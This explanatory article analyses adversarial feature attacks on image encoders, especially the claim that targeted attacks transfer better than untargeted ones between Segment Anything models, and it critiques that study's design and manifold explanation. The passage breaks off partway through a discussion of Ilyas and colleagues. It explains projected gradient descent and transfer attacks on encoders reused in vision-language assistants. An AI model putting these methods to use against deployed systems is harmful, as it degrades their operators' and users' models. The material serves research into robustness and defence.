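# Why targeted feature attacks on image encoders can transfer better than untargeted ones, and what that says about the image manifold

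## Image encoders, feature attacks, transfer and the image manifold

An image encoder is the part of a computer-vision model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The rest of the model works only from these features. An attacker can alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still change its features a lot. An untargeted feature attack pushes the features away from their original values, while a targeted one pulls them towards the features of another picture. Attackers often have no access to the model they want to disrupt, so they compute the alteration on a model they do have and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the other model. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, found that targeted attacks transfer better than untargeted ones between models of the Segment Anything family, which cut objects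 out of photographs. They inferred that the alterations that transfer point along the "image manifold", the set of natural images. Papers use several of these terms in more than one sense, which causes much of the apparent disagreement about the finding.

### What an image encoder computes

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list $x$ of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. The encoder is a function $f$ that maps $x$ to a much shorter list $f(x)$, the feature vector. The 18 encoders studied in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) have feature vectors with between 384 and 1,536 entries. Training adjusts $f$ until pictures with similar content get similar features. A small extra component can then use $f(x)$ to detect whether the picture shows a dog.

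Most current encoders are vision transformers. They cut the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and output one vector for each patch and one, the class token, for the whole image. A task that needs a single vector per image can use the class token or the average of the patch vectors. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), which compares encoders for catching people who hold a photograph or a mask up to a face-recognition camera, uses the class token for most of its encoders and the patch average for one. Tasks that depend on where things are in the image keep the whole grid of patch vectors.

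Encoders also differ in how they were trained. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures, pulling the features of each picture and its caption together and keeping unrelated pairs apart. SigLIP is a variant that drops the comparisons across a whole batch of pairs, and *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) reports that many later systems adopted it. DINO learned from pictures alone. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) reports that CLIP-type encoders also had up to 100 times as much training data as DINO. Two encoders can therefore recognise a dog equally well but arrange their features quite differently.

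Training an encoder is expensive, and many good ones are public, so developers reuse them. LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures, joins CLIP's encoder to the language model Vicuna (*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, 2026). OpenFlamingo also uses CLIP's encoder (*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, 2026). Developers often leave the encoder unchanged. Yang, Tang and colleagues built 210 multimodal systems from 70 encoders and three language models (*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). They first trained only a small connecting layer, then trained that layer and the language model together, without changing the encoder.

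This habit creates a security risk. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can develop an attack on a published encoder and then use it against any system that contains that encoder. If the system uses exactly the same encoder and prepares the image in the same way, the attack will produce the same features. Attacking a system with a different encoder is harder.

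The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, has three parts. An image encoder $f$ computes the features of the photograph. A prompt encoder $h$ does the same for the user's prompt $p$, which may be a click, a box or a rough outline. A mask decoder $g$ combines the two into a mask $M$, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the object:

$$M = g(f(x),\, h(p))$$

In *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023), the encoder turns a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid of vectors with 256 entries each, about a million numbers. The encoder runs once per picture, and the decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's compute, so a user can try many prompts on the same features. An attacker who corrupts the features $f(x)$ can therefore spoil the answers to all of those prompts, which is why Lu and colleagues targeted the encoder. According to the paper's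 supplement, any network with a grid-shaped output could serve as the encoder, so models with the same three parts need not have similar encoders.

Newer versions rely even more on a shared encoder. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) keeps a prompt encoder and a mask decoder in the component that tracks objects through a video, and adds a detector that finds every object matching a phrase such as "yellow school bus". Both components use the same encoder, the Perception Encoder. According to Meta's announcement of the faster *SAM 3.1* (2026), that encoder is open source and SAM 3 already powers a furniture preview on Facebook Marketplace.

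### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change that an attacker makes to an image's pixels to cause a model to make a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph $x$ "panda" but gives a different label to $x+\delta$, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart.

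To keep the change $\delta$ faint, the attacker limits how much any colour value may change. This limit is the budget $\epsilon$, so $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction. A pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 40 can end up with red from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48. A change of this size, about 3% of the full range, is hard to see on a textured surface.

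The cap applies to each colour value separately, though, so an attack can change all 150,528 values by the full amount and choose the changes so that their effects add up. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the perturbation can reach $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$, about twelve times the length of a change that takes a single colour value from zero to full brightness.

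Perturbation budgets vary between papers, which matters when comparing them. Pulfer and colleagues used 8/255 and, to make comparisons fair, also fixed the average size of the change at the equivalent of roughly two and a half brightness levels per value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, allowed 16/255.

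The usual way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD), a loop that needs full access to a model:

1. Start with no perturbation, or with very faint random noise.
2. Run the model on $x+\delta$ and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the attack has got. Then compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each colour value, whether raising it slightly would help or hurt.
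3. Move every colour value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that helps.
4. Pull any value that has moved by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit, keep all values within the range of valid colours, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is the "projection". When the attacker wants to increase a loss $L$, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write one round of the loop as

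$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 rounds. Wang and colleagues took steps of 1.6/255. They ran 10 rounds for untargeted attacks on classifiers, just enough to reach the limit of 16/255, but 300 rounds for targeted ones. A comparison of untargeted and targeted attacks is hard to interpret unless both get the same number of rounds, or enough rounds that more would make no difference.

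### Pushing features away and pulling them towards a target

Let $D$ be some distance between feature vectors. The untargeted feature attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

and the targeted feature attack, with target image $t$, solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(t)\big)$$

Neither formula contains a class label or a mask, so the attacker does not need to know what the rest of the system does with the features. Pulfer and colleagues therefore call such attacks "task-agnostic".

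The untargeted attack is less constrained than the targeted one because it can move the features in any direction away from $f(x)$. At $\delta = 0$, the distance from $f(x)$ to itself is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. PGD therefore starts from the random noise in step 1 and then amplifies whatever moves this particular model's features fastest. The targeted attack moves the features toward those of $t$ from the first iteration. It rarely reaches them, since a budget of 8/255 leaves $x+\delta$ looking like $x$ and nothing like $t$.

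Most papers choose one of two measures for $D$. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

$$\|u-v\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares only directions:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, so an attacker who wants to move two feature vectors apart makes it small. It ignores length, so the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though the Euclidean distance between them is 5. If all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between $u$ and $v$ equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so the two measures always agree on which of two vectors is closer to a third.

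Cosine similarities from different papers are not on a common scale. If an encoder gives two pictures the features (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98 because both share the large first entry. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), lowers the similarity to −1. Pulfer and colleagues found that some encoders have features centred far from zero, and they subtract the mean before comparing features. Lu and colleagues flatten the whole feature grid into one vector and take the cosine without subtracting the mean.

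Results from Yang and colleagues, which don't involve attacks, suggest how much such choices can matter. They ranked encoders by whether pictures with similar features also had captions with similar features. The ranking's correlation with the finished systems' performance was 0.19 with raw similarities and 0.78 after they rescaled the features so that a few directions no longer dominated.

### Transfer, and three ways to measure it

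The attacker computes $\delta$ on a surrogate model, without using the separate victim model. Transfer is the effect of $\delta$ on the victim.

A stronger attack on the surrogate can transfer worse. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and tested them on other classifiers. With one large step, ResNet-50 misclassified 49.2% of the pictures and VGG-16 misclassified 54.6%. With ten small steps, the rate rose to 99.6% for ResNet-50 but fell to 36.5% for VGG-16 and from 11.9% to 7.5% for a vision transformer. The usual explanation is that the extra steps overfit to ResNet-50, exploiting peculiarities that the other networks do not share. Many of the techniques that Gu and colleagues survey, such as randomly resizing the picture at each step, are meant to prevent this overfitting.

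"Transfers better" can mean several things, depending on what a study records on the victim.

*Feature disturbance* is how far the victim's features move, regardless of direction. One measure is the drop in cosine similarity between $f_v(x)$ and $f_v(x+\delta)$, where $f_v$ is the victim's encoder. Researchers can compute feature disturbance for an encoder with no task attached.

*Error*, or for segmentation *mask damage*, is how much worse the victim's final output gets. For a classifier, it is the share of pictures the victim gets wrong. For a segmentation model, it is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and correct masks share divided by the area they cover together. Two masks of 100 pixels that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 33%. The mean IoU over many masks is the mIoU, and a lower mIoU means a stronger attack. Lu and colleagues also count the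 masks whose IoU falls below 50% and below 10%.

*Target success* is the share of perturbed pictures that the victim takes for the chosen target.

Suppose the picture shows a cat, the target image shows a dog, and the victim model labels the attacked picture "fox". The attack has disturbed the features and caused an error, but it has not hit the target. If the target belongs to a different class, hitting it always counts as an error, but errors rarely hit the target. Feature disturbance and error are less closely linked. A small change in the features may cause an error if the model only barely classified the original picture correctly, and a large change may leave the label the same if it is in a direction that has little effect on the rest of the model.

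The word "targeted" adds to the confusion because it can describe either the attacker's objective or the researcher's measure of success. In the literature on classifiers, it describes both. Gu and colleagues count a targeted attack as transferring only if the victim model outputs the chosen class. Lu and colleagues used a target image to steer the perturbation, then measured how far the features moved and how much the masks degraded. They did not require the victim model to segment the picture as if it were the target. A study in which targeted attacks seldom make an unseen classifier output the chosen class would therefore not be evidence against their finding.

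A smaller problem is that papers divide by different totals when they calculate the fooling rate. Gu and colleagues divide by only the perturbed pictures that fooled the surrogate, whereas Wang and colleagues divide by all perturbed pictures. If 600 of 1,000 perturbed pictures fool the surrogate, and 300 of those and no others fool the victim, the same attack scores 50% by the first method and 30% by the second.

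Gu and colleagues describe two finer measures of transfer, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2021. The first divides the damage a perturbation computed on the surrogate does to the victim by the damage done by one computed on the victim itself. The second tests whether the outputs of surrogate and victim shift in consistently related directions, which can't be determined from feature disturbance alone.

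### The image manifold

Suppose a camera photographs a cup on a turntable under a lamp with a dimmer. Each photograph has 150,528 colour values, but two numbers determine them all, the angle of the turntable and the brightness of the lamp. The possible photographs therefore form a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The sheet is curved, because the average of two photographs taken at different angles is a double exposure with two faint handles. On a flat sheet, the average would be a photograph of the cup turned halfway between them.

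The manifold hypothesis extends this idea to natural images in general. It holds that they vary in far more than two ways, but in far fewer ways than there are pixels, and that they lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional set called the image manifold. Nearly every other point in pixel space looks like television static. Turning the cup by one degree changes the image in an on-manifold direction, while adding static to the photograph changes it in an off-manifold direction.

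A perturbation can lie partly along the manifold and partly off it. If the manifold has $m$ dimensions and pixel space has $d$, a perturbation in a random direction has on average only $m/d$ of its squared length along the manifold. For the cup that is about one part in 75,000, and if natural images varied in a thousand independent ways it would still be under 1%. Adversarial perturbations are not random, since they follow a model's gradient, so how much of them lies along the manifold has to be measured. PGD does nothing to keep them there. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) treats this as a defect and tries to suppress the off-manifold part with operations such as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels. These are rough substitutes for the manifold, because resizing also removes natural fine detail.

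Some researchers have used the hypothesis to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argue that a model trains only on natural images, so it behaves well on the manifold and erratically just off it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that this cannot be the full explanation, since Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. That objection does not apply to the narrower claim about transfer, which is that among perturbations that fool the surrogate, those closer to the manifold are more likely to affect the victim.

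"Closer to the manifold" is ambiguous. If it means that the perturbed image still looks natural, it does little to explain why one attack transfers and another does not, because this is true of almost any attack with a small budget. If $x$ lies on the manifold, then $x+\delta$ is at most $\|\delta\|$ away from it, whether the attack is untargeted or targeted.

A different claim is that the features of the perturbed picture lie among the features of natural images. A targeted attack aims for this because $f(t)$ comes from a real picture, while an untargeted attack may push the features into a region that no natural image maps to. But this claim only concerns the feature space of one encoder. The perturbation could still look like static, and the same perturbed picture could have unnatural features in the victim encoder.

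The strongest claim is that the perturbation itself points along the manifold, so that adding it changes the picture as turning the cup would. Choosing a natural target image does not guarantee this. The images on the straight line from a photograph of the cup facing left to one of it facing right are double exposures, and the first small step along that line adds a faint second cup, whereas a real rotation would shift the edges of the first. Lu and colleagues state their conclusion in terms of where perturbations point relative to the manifold, but they compared feature disturbance between the surrogate and the victim.

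## The comparison on Segment Anything models

Lu and colleagues wanted to help artists protect their images from segmentation models. An artist would add a faint perturbation to an image before posting it, so that a model could not cut objects out of it. The perturbation would have to work on models the artist had never seen and for any prompt a user tried.

Lu and colleagues began with the mask attack from *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which lowers the decoder's output for one or more chosen prompts until the masks disappear. They found that these perturbations depend heavily on the prompt. One computed for a click or a box did almost nothing when the user typed a phrase instead, and one computed for a phrase had little effect on a box. Because all prompts share the same image features, Lu and colleagues switched to attacking the encoder. They then had to choose between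 pushing the features away from the original and pulling them towards a target.

### The histogram test

Lu and colleagues used TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations) for the push and AA (the activation attack) for the pull, both of which other researchers had developed for image classifiers. They ran each attack on the first 100 pictures of SA-1B, the dataset Meta trained SAM on. For each picture, they computed the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed features, once in the surrogate and once in a victim with a similar architecture and similar training data. A similarity near 1 means the features hardly moved.

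TAP lowered the similarities in the surrogate but barely changed them in the victim, where the perturbed features still looked normal. AA lowered the similarities in both models by about the same amount. This difference is the basis for the claim that targeted attacks transfer better.

Lu and colleagues published the comparison as a pair of histograms, without averages or the names of the two models, so the contrast is qualitative. They also did not subtract the mean before taking the cosine, so a large component shared across the victim's features could hide much of their movement. This makes it risky to compare the surrogate with the victim, but it matters less when comparing TAP with AA on the same victim, because the same distortion applies to both.

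### The test on 98,875 masks

The larger experiment measured damage to masks. Lu and colleagues used the first 1,000 pictures from the same dataset, which have 98,875 annotated masks. They computed every perturbation on SAM-B, the smallest of Meta's three original models, with 91 million parameters, and tested it on SAM-L (308 million), SAM-H (636 million) and FastSAM, a faster model by another group with a different architecture. The perturbation limit was 8/255 and each attack took 40 steps of 2/255, so it could reach the limit in four steps and use the other 36 to refine the perturbation. For each mask they tried five random clicks and three sizes of box, and compared the model's output with the annotation.

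They added a second untargeted attack and a second targeted one. They describe the untargeted attack, ILPD (intermediate-level perturbation decay), as a refined version of TAP. The targeted attack, PATA (prompt-agnostic target attack), builds on AA and adds a term meant to make the perturbed picture's features more dominant. The table gives the mIoU in per cent, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. A lower mIoU means a stronger attack.

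| Attack | Type | SAM-B (surrogate) | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | untargeted | 63.49 ± 32.58 | 75.12 ± 27.83 | 77.36 ± 26.21 | 37.67 ± 40.89 |
| ILPD | untargeted | 63.21 ± 32.54 | 75.17 ± 27.75 | 77.52 ± 26.02 | 37.84 ± 40.84 |
| AA | targeted | 61.06 ± 32.33 | 70.70 ± 29.74 | 72.87 ± 28.61 | 32.64 ± 39.58 |
| PATA | targeted | 61.36 ± 32.31 | 70.81 ± 29.73 | 73.07 ± 28.49 | 32.74 ± 39.56 |
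| Lead of AA over TAP | | 2.43 | 4.42 | 4.49 | 5.03 |
| Lead of PATA over ILPD | | 1.85 | 4.36 | 4.45 | 5.10 |

Both targeted attacks beat both untargeted ones on all four models, and their lead is about twice as large on each victim as on the surrogate. Switching from TAP to AA raises the share of seriously wrong masks, those that overlap the annotation by less than half, from 17.0% to 21.5% on SAM-L and from 14.6% to 19.1% on SAM-H.

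These gaps are small compared with the variation between masks. On SAM-L, AA's lead of 4.4 points is about 15% of one standard deviation. Many masks survive either attack and many others fail under either, so knowing which attack was used helps little in predicting what will happen to any single object.

That does not mean the average gap is due to chance, because the standard deviation measures the spread across masks, not the uncertainty of their mean. If the 98,875 masks were independent, the mean would be accurate to about a tenth of a point. But all the masks in one picture share the same perturbation, so a cautious estimate treats each of the 1,000 pictures as a single observation. The standard error of the difference between AA and TAP is then about 1.3 points on SAM-L, and AA's lead is between 2.8 and 3.7 standard errors on the three victims but only 1.7 on the surrogate. The comparison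 should be more precise than this estimate suggests, because both attacks ran on the same pictures. AA's lead on the victims is therefore probably real for this set of pictures. A claim about transfer requires that lead to be larger than the lead on the surrogate, which is less certain. The difference between the two leads is only about two points, and Lu and colleagues did not test it.

### The inference about the image manifold

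Lu and colleagues concluded from the histograms that "the guidance from inside the image manifold is indispensable". In their conference abstract, they say more loosely that the best direction "should be along the image distribution". They limit the conclusion to foundation segmentation models, which are large models such as SAM that can segment objects they were not specifically trained to recognise.

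The limit follows from Lu and colleagues' explanation. A classifier learns features that distinguish classes, so they expect almost any push away from the original features to introduce features of some other class, which will also affect another classifier. SAM learns to outline objects without naming them. A push away from the original features may therefore be "meaningless random noise" to another SAM model, which has learned to ignore such noise, while the features of a real picture give a direction that all the models respond to. In the supplement, they add that pixel space has so many dimensions that an untargeted attack easily strays from the distribution of images.

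In their list of contributions, Lu and colleagues write that their findings "somehow disagree with previous observations on semantic segmentation models or classifiers". A page later they write that earlier work had given no clear evidence for either kind of attack on those models. The second statement is more accurate for AA, because *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced AA, compared it only with other targeted attacks in its main tests. Lu and colleagues did not run TAP and AA on a classifier, so the contrast with classifiers is part of their explanation and not something they measured.

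The inference also goes beyond what the experiment tested. AA used natural pictures as targets and TAP used no target, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having a natural target from the effect of having any fixed target. Nobody varied how natural the target was or measured how far any perturbation lay from the image manifold.

### Differences between the attacks other than the target

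TAP and AA are not the same attack with and without a target. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, defined TAP as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\sum_{d}\big\|T(L_d(x+\delta))-T(L_d(x))\big\|_2+\eta\,R(\delta)$$

The first term, $\ell$, is a classifier's loss for the correct label $y$. The second adds up how far the features move in many layers $d$ of the network, where $L_d$ is the output of layer $d$ and $T$ shrinks large values so that a few don't dominate. The third is larger for smooth perturbations. It averages $\delta$ over 3×3 pixel blocks and adds up the absolute values, which are small if neighbouring changes cancel out. Zhou, Hou and colleagues included it because networks tend to average away fine-grained noise.

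AA, as Inkawhich and colleagues defined it, has a single term and uses a single layer $L$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|f_L(x+\delta)-f_L(t)\big\|_2$$

It also uses momentum, so each step follows a running sum of past gradients rather than the latest one alone. To choose the target image $t$, Inkawhich and colleagues picked a class at random, then searched a small library for the image of that class whose features were furthest from those of the original.

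SAM's encoder has no class labels, so TAP's first term, which depends on labels, cannot apply to it in its original form. Lu and colleagues write only that TAP drives the features away in Minkowski distance, a family of measures that includes Euclidean distance. They do not say which layers they used for TAP or AA, whether TAP kept its smoothness term, or how they chose AA's target images. They also do not describe how they started TAP. The original attack starts from the unperturbed image and relies on the label term for its first step, so without that term it needs some random noise to start.

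ILPD depends on labels even more. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, split a classifier into early layers $h$ and later layers $g$ and solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\Big(g\big(h(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}(h(x+\delta)-h(x))\big),\,y\Big)$$

ILPD divides the change in the intermediate features by a number $\gamma$, usually two or more, and looks for a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss even after this reduction, which gives the full-strength perturbation a margin. Without a class label $y$ this loss can't be computed, and Lu and colleagues do not explain what they used instead. ILPD beat earlier attacks by about ten percentage points on average on classifiers trained on ImageNet, but on the SAM models it always differs from TAP by less than 0.3 points. The adapted version may have lost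 what made ILPD effective, in which case it adds little as a second example of an untargeted attack. PATA is not a separate test of targeted attacks either, because it shares AA's basic objective.

Some of these differences probably do not explain AA's lead. *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (Zheng, Zhang and Hao, 2023), which introduced PATA, measured how closely the masks of a perturbed picture matched those of the target image, so a higher score means a stronger attack. The choice of distance made little difference on the surrogate, where the score was 74.5% with a loss based on cosine similarity, 75.7% with squared Euclidean distance and 75.5% with a compromise between squared and absolute error. The paper did not test this choice for untargeted attacks. Adding momentum lowered the score from 26.4% to 22.8% on SAM-L and from 22.8% to 21.0% on SAM-H. Lu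 and colleagues also found that momentum weakened their new attack on both of these models. If their version of AA kept its momentum, this more likely hurt the attack than helped it.

The choice of layers is harder to dismiss. Inkawhich and colleagues found that it has a large effect on how well AA transfers. A lead of four or five points could come from AA using a better layer than TAP rather than from its use of a target image.

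The baselines also seem to have been weaker than they should have been. Attack-SAM-K is the version of Attack-SAM that spreads many prompts over the picture. Zhang and colleagues reported that, with 400 prompts and a budget of 8/255, it reduced the mIoU to 9.7% for a prompt outside that set. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Attack-SAM-K left an mIoU of 68.1% on SAM-B, even though they had computed the attack on that model. Zheng and colleagues reported that pictures perturbed with PATA produced masks on SAM-B that overlapped the target's masks by 75.7%. That should leave little overlap with the correct masks, but Lu and colleagues found that PATA still left an overlap of 61.4% with the annotations. Part of the difference may come from Lu and colleagues' use of boxes as well as clicks, because a box gives the model the object's rough location even if the features are badly corrupted. This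 probably doesn't explain all of it.

Stronger attacks on the same models exist. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) reports that a standard momentum attack on SAM-B left an mIoU of 5.2% on SAM-B, 24.1% on SAM-L and 35.0% on SAM-H. The set-ups differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but TAP's were far higher, at 63.5%, 75.1% and 77.4%. Lu and colleagues may have compared a weak untargeted attack with a weak targeted one, and the ranking of the two could change if both worked properly.

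### The missing clean score

Lu and colleagues do not report an mIoU for unperturbed pictures. Even on a clean picture, a SAM model does not reproduce the annotations perfectly, especially when the only prompt is a single click. A click on a dog's collar, for example, could mean the collar or the whole dog. The score without an attack is therefore below 100%, and readers can't calculate how much each attack lowered it without knowing its value. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Attack-SAM* by comparing each mask with the one that the same model produced for the clean picture, which makes the score without an attack 100% by definition.

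SAM-L's clean score was presumably between 77.1% and 100%, because Attack-SAM-K left it at 77.1% and an attack is unlikely to improve the masks. If the clean score was 77.1%, TAP lowered it by 2.0 points and AA by 6.4, more than three times as much. If it was 100%, TAP lowered it by 24.9 points and AA by 29.3, only 18% more.

The share of the damage that transfers is just as uncertain. If SAM-B and SAM-L both scored 80% on clean pictures, TAP's damage on SAM-L would be 30% of its damage on SAM-B, and AA's would be 49%. If both scored 90%, the shares would be 56% and 67%. As long as the two models have similar clean scores, a larger share of the damage transfers for AA than for TAP, but the size of the difference depends on those scores, which Lu and colleagues left out.

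Another weakness of the comparison is that AA is the stronger attack on the surrogate, so it might do more damage to the victims simply because it does more damage everywhere. If AA's extra 2.4 points on SAM-B carried over at TAP's rate of 30% to 56%, they would add between 0.7 and 1.4 points on SAM-L. AA actually leads by 4.4 points there, so its extra strength leaves at least 3 points unexplained.

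The share of nearly destroyed masks supports the same conclusion. On SAM-B, 13.12% of masks fell below an overlap of 10% under TAP and 13.11% under AA, so by this measure the two attacks were equally strong on the surrogate. The figures were 6.68% and 8.67% on SAM-L, and 5.31% and 7.39% on SAM-H. AA transferred better in this experiment, but it is unclear whether the target image was the reason.

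The lack of a clean score matters most for FastSAM. Its mIoU was 37.7% under TAP and almost the same, 38.1%, under Attack-SAM-K, which was clearly the weakest attack on the other models. The low score under TAP therefore may not mean that TAP is a strong attack on FastSAM. Lu and colleagues suggest that FastSAM is fragile because its developers trained it on only 2% of SA-1B. FastSAM may also have matched the annotations poorly before any attack.

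### One surrogate and closely related victims

The comparison of TAP with AA uses only SAM-B as a surrogate. Lu and colleagues also tried SAM-L and SAM-H as surrogates, but only for their new attack, which pulls the features towards those of a deformed copy of the original picture.

The victim models are closely related to SAM-B. Meta built SAM-B, SAM-L and SAM-H to the same design, with vision transformers of three sizes as encoders. Zheng and colleagues note that all three use the same decoder structure, though with different parameters. FastSAM has a different architecture but was trained on a sample of the same images. Encoders trained on the same data may learn similar features for a target image, and if so, an attack that pulls another image's features towards the target's would transfer for that reason alone.

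Lu and colleagues' new attack did not transfer to SEEM, a segmentation model outside this family, trained with class labels on a different dataset. They attribute the failure to the class information in SEEM's features. This fits their view that models trained with and without labels respond differently, but SEEM's training images also differ from SAM's, and Lu and colleagues do not report results for TAP or AA on SEEM.

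*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing SAM attacks, including the one by Lu and colleagues, on SAM 2, Meta's video successor to SAM. With a budget of 10/255, the attacks fooled SAM but largely failed on SAM 2. DarkSAM, for example, cut SAM's performance by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. The difference does not come from the encoder alone, because SAM 2 also remembers earlier frames of a video, which helps it recover from a corrupted one. Still, the results suggest that success against SAM-L and SAM-H is a poor guide to success against models outside the original family.

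### A matched comparison

A better experiment would use one attack with two objectives, one untargeted and one targeted. Both versions would use the same encoder layer, distance $D$, initial random noise, and number and size of steps. Any difference in transfer would then come from the objective.

To test the role of the manifold, an experimenter could run the targeted version with unnatural targets as well as natural ones. The unnatural targets could include television static, a photograph cut into small squares and shuffled, or an artificial feature vector as far from $f(x)$ as the features of a real picture. If these worked as well as photographs, and all of them beat the untargeted version, the benefit would come from having a fixed target. If only photographs helped, the case for the manifold would be much stronger. Using several targets per picture would show how much the result depends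 on the choice of target.

The experimenter should also compare the attacks at equal strength, by recording the damage to the surrogate and to each victim after every step and plotting one against the other. Measuring only at step 40 can mislead, because one attack's damage to a victim might already be falling while the other's is still growing. Li and colleagues found that, after some initial steps of an ordinary attack on a classifier, the gradients of a surrogate and a victim agreed less and less.

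The results would need to include every model's score on clean images, and error estimates that count each picture, rather than each mask, as one sample. Each model should serve as the surrogate in turn, and the victims should include some trained on different data, such as SEEM. The experimenter would also have to estimate how much of each perturbation lies along the image manifold, for instance with a generative model trained on photographs, because a natural target does not guarantee an on-manifold perturbation.

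## Three explanations of why a target helps, and what each predicts

If targeted attacks kept their advantage in a matched comparison, at least three explanations would still be possible. The manifold explanation is that encoders respond alike only to natural images, so only steps towards natural images affect them all in the same way. The class-structure explanation is that untargeted attacks work well on models that learned to tell classes apart and badly on models, such as SAM, that did not. The sensitivity explanation is that an untargeted attack finds the change the surrogate is most sensitive to, and other models may not be as sensitive to that change. More than one explanation could be true, and Lu and colleagues combine the manifold and class-structure explanations.

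### The manifold explanation

Training on natural images determines how an encoder's features change when a cup turns or the light dims, but has little effect on how they respond to a particular pattern of static.

A little calculus makes this more precise. Suppose that, for natural images, some fixed matrix $A$ converts the surrogate's features into the victim's, so that $f_v(x) = A f(x)$ for every $x$ on the manifold. Two functions that agree everywhere on a curve also have the same slope along it. For a small step $\tau$ along the manifold, therefore,

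$$J_v\,\tau = A\,J\,\tau$$

Here $J$ is the surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix that turns a small change in the pixels into the resulting change in features, and $J_v$ is the victim's. A step along the manifold that moves the surrogate's features also moves the victim's, unless $A$ shrinks that movement. No such equation holds for a step off the manifold, so the two encoders may respond quite differently. Since nearly all directions in pixel space lead off the manifold, an attack that can move in any direction will probably end up in one where the encoders respond differently.

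The argument depends on different encoders representing natural images similarly, and there is some evidence that they do. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites Huh and colleagues (2024) and Jha and colleagues (2025), who argue that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models grow, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. However, when Gupta and colleagues compared assistants that join an image encoder to a language model, no two of them represented the same pictures similarly at the output of the connecting layer.

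The argument also needs encoders to disagree off the manifold, and convergence is not evidence that they do. Researchers usually compare encoders on natural pictures that differ a lot from one another. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) points out that encoders that look similar in such comparisons can still respond very differently to small distortions of a single picture. This is compatible with the manifold explanation, but those distortions could also lie along the manifold.

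Choosing a natural image as the target also does not keep the attack on the image manifold, because the attack will use any off-manifold pattern that moves the surrogate's features towards the target's.

### The class-structure explanation

Lu and colleagues' argument about classes can be stated geometrically. A classifier's features must let a simple final layer separate the classes. If the regions for different classes fill most of the feature space, a large enough push in any direction moves an image's features into the region of a wrong class. SAM's feature space doesn't have to contain such regions.

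The best-known account of why attacks transfer between classifiers gives this explanation a mechanism. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that pictures contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, although people cannot see them. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns a picture into a number, which is broader than the entries of an encoder's feature vector. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

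$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

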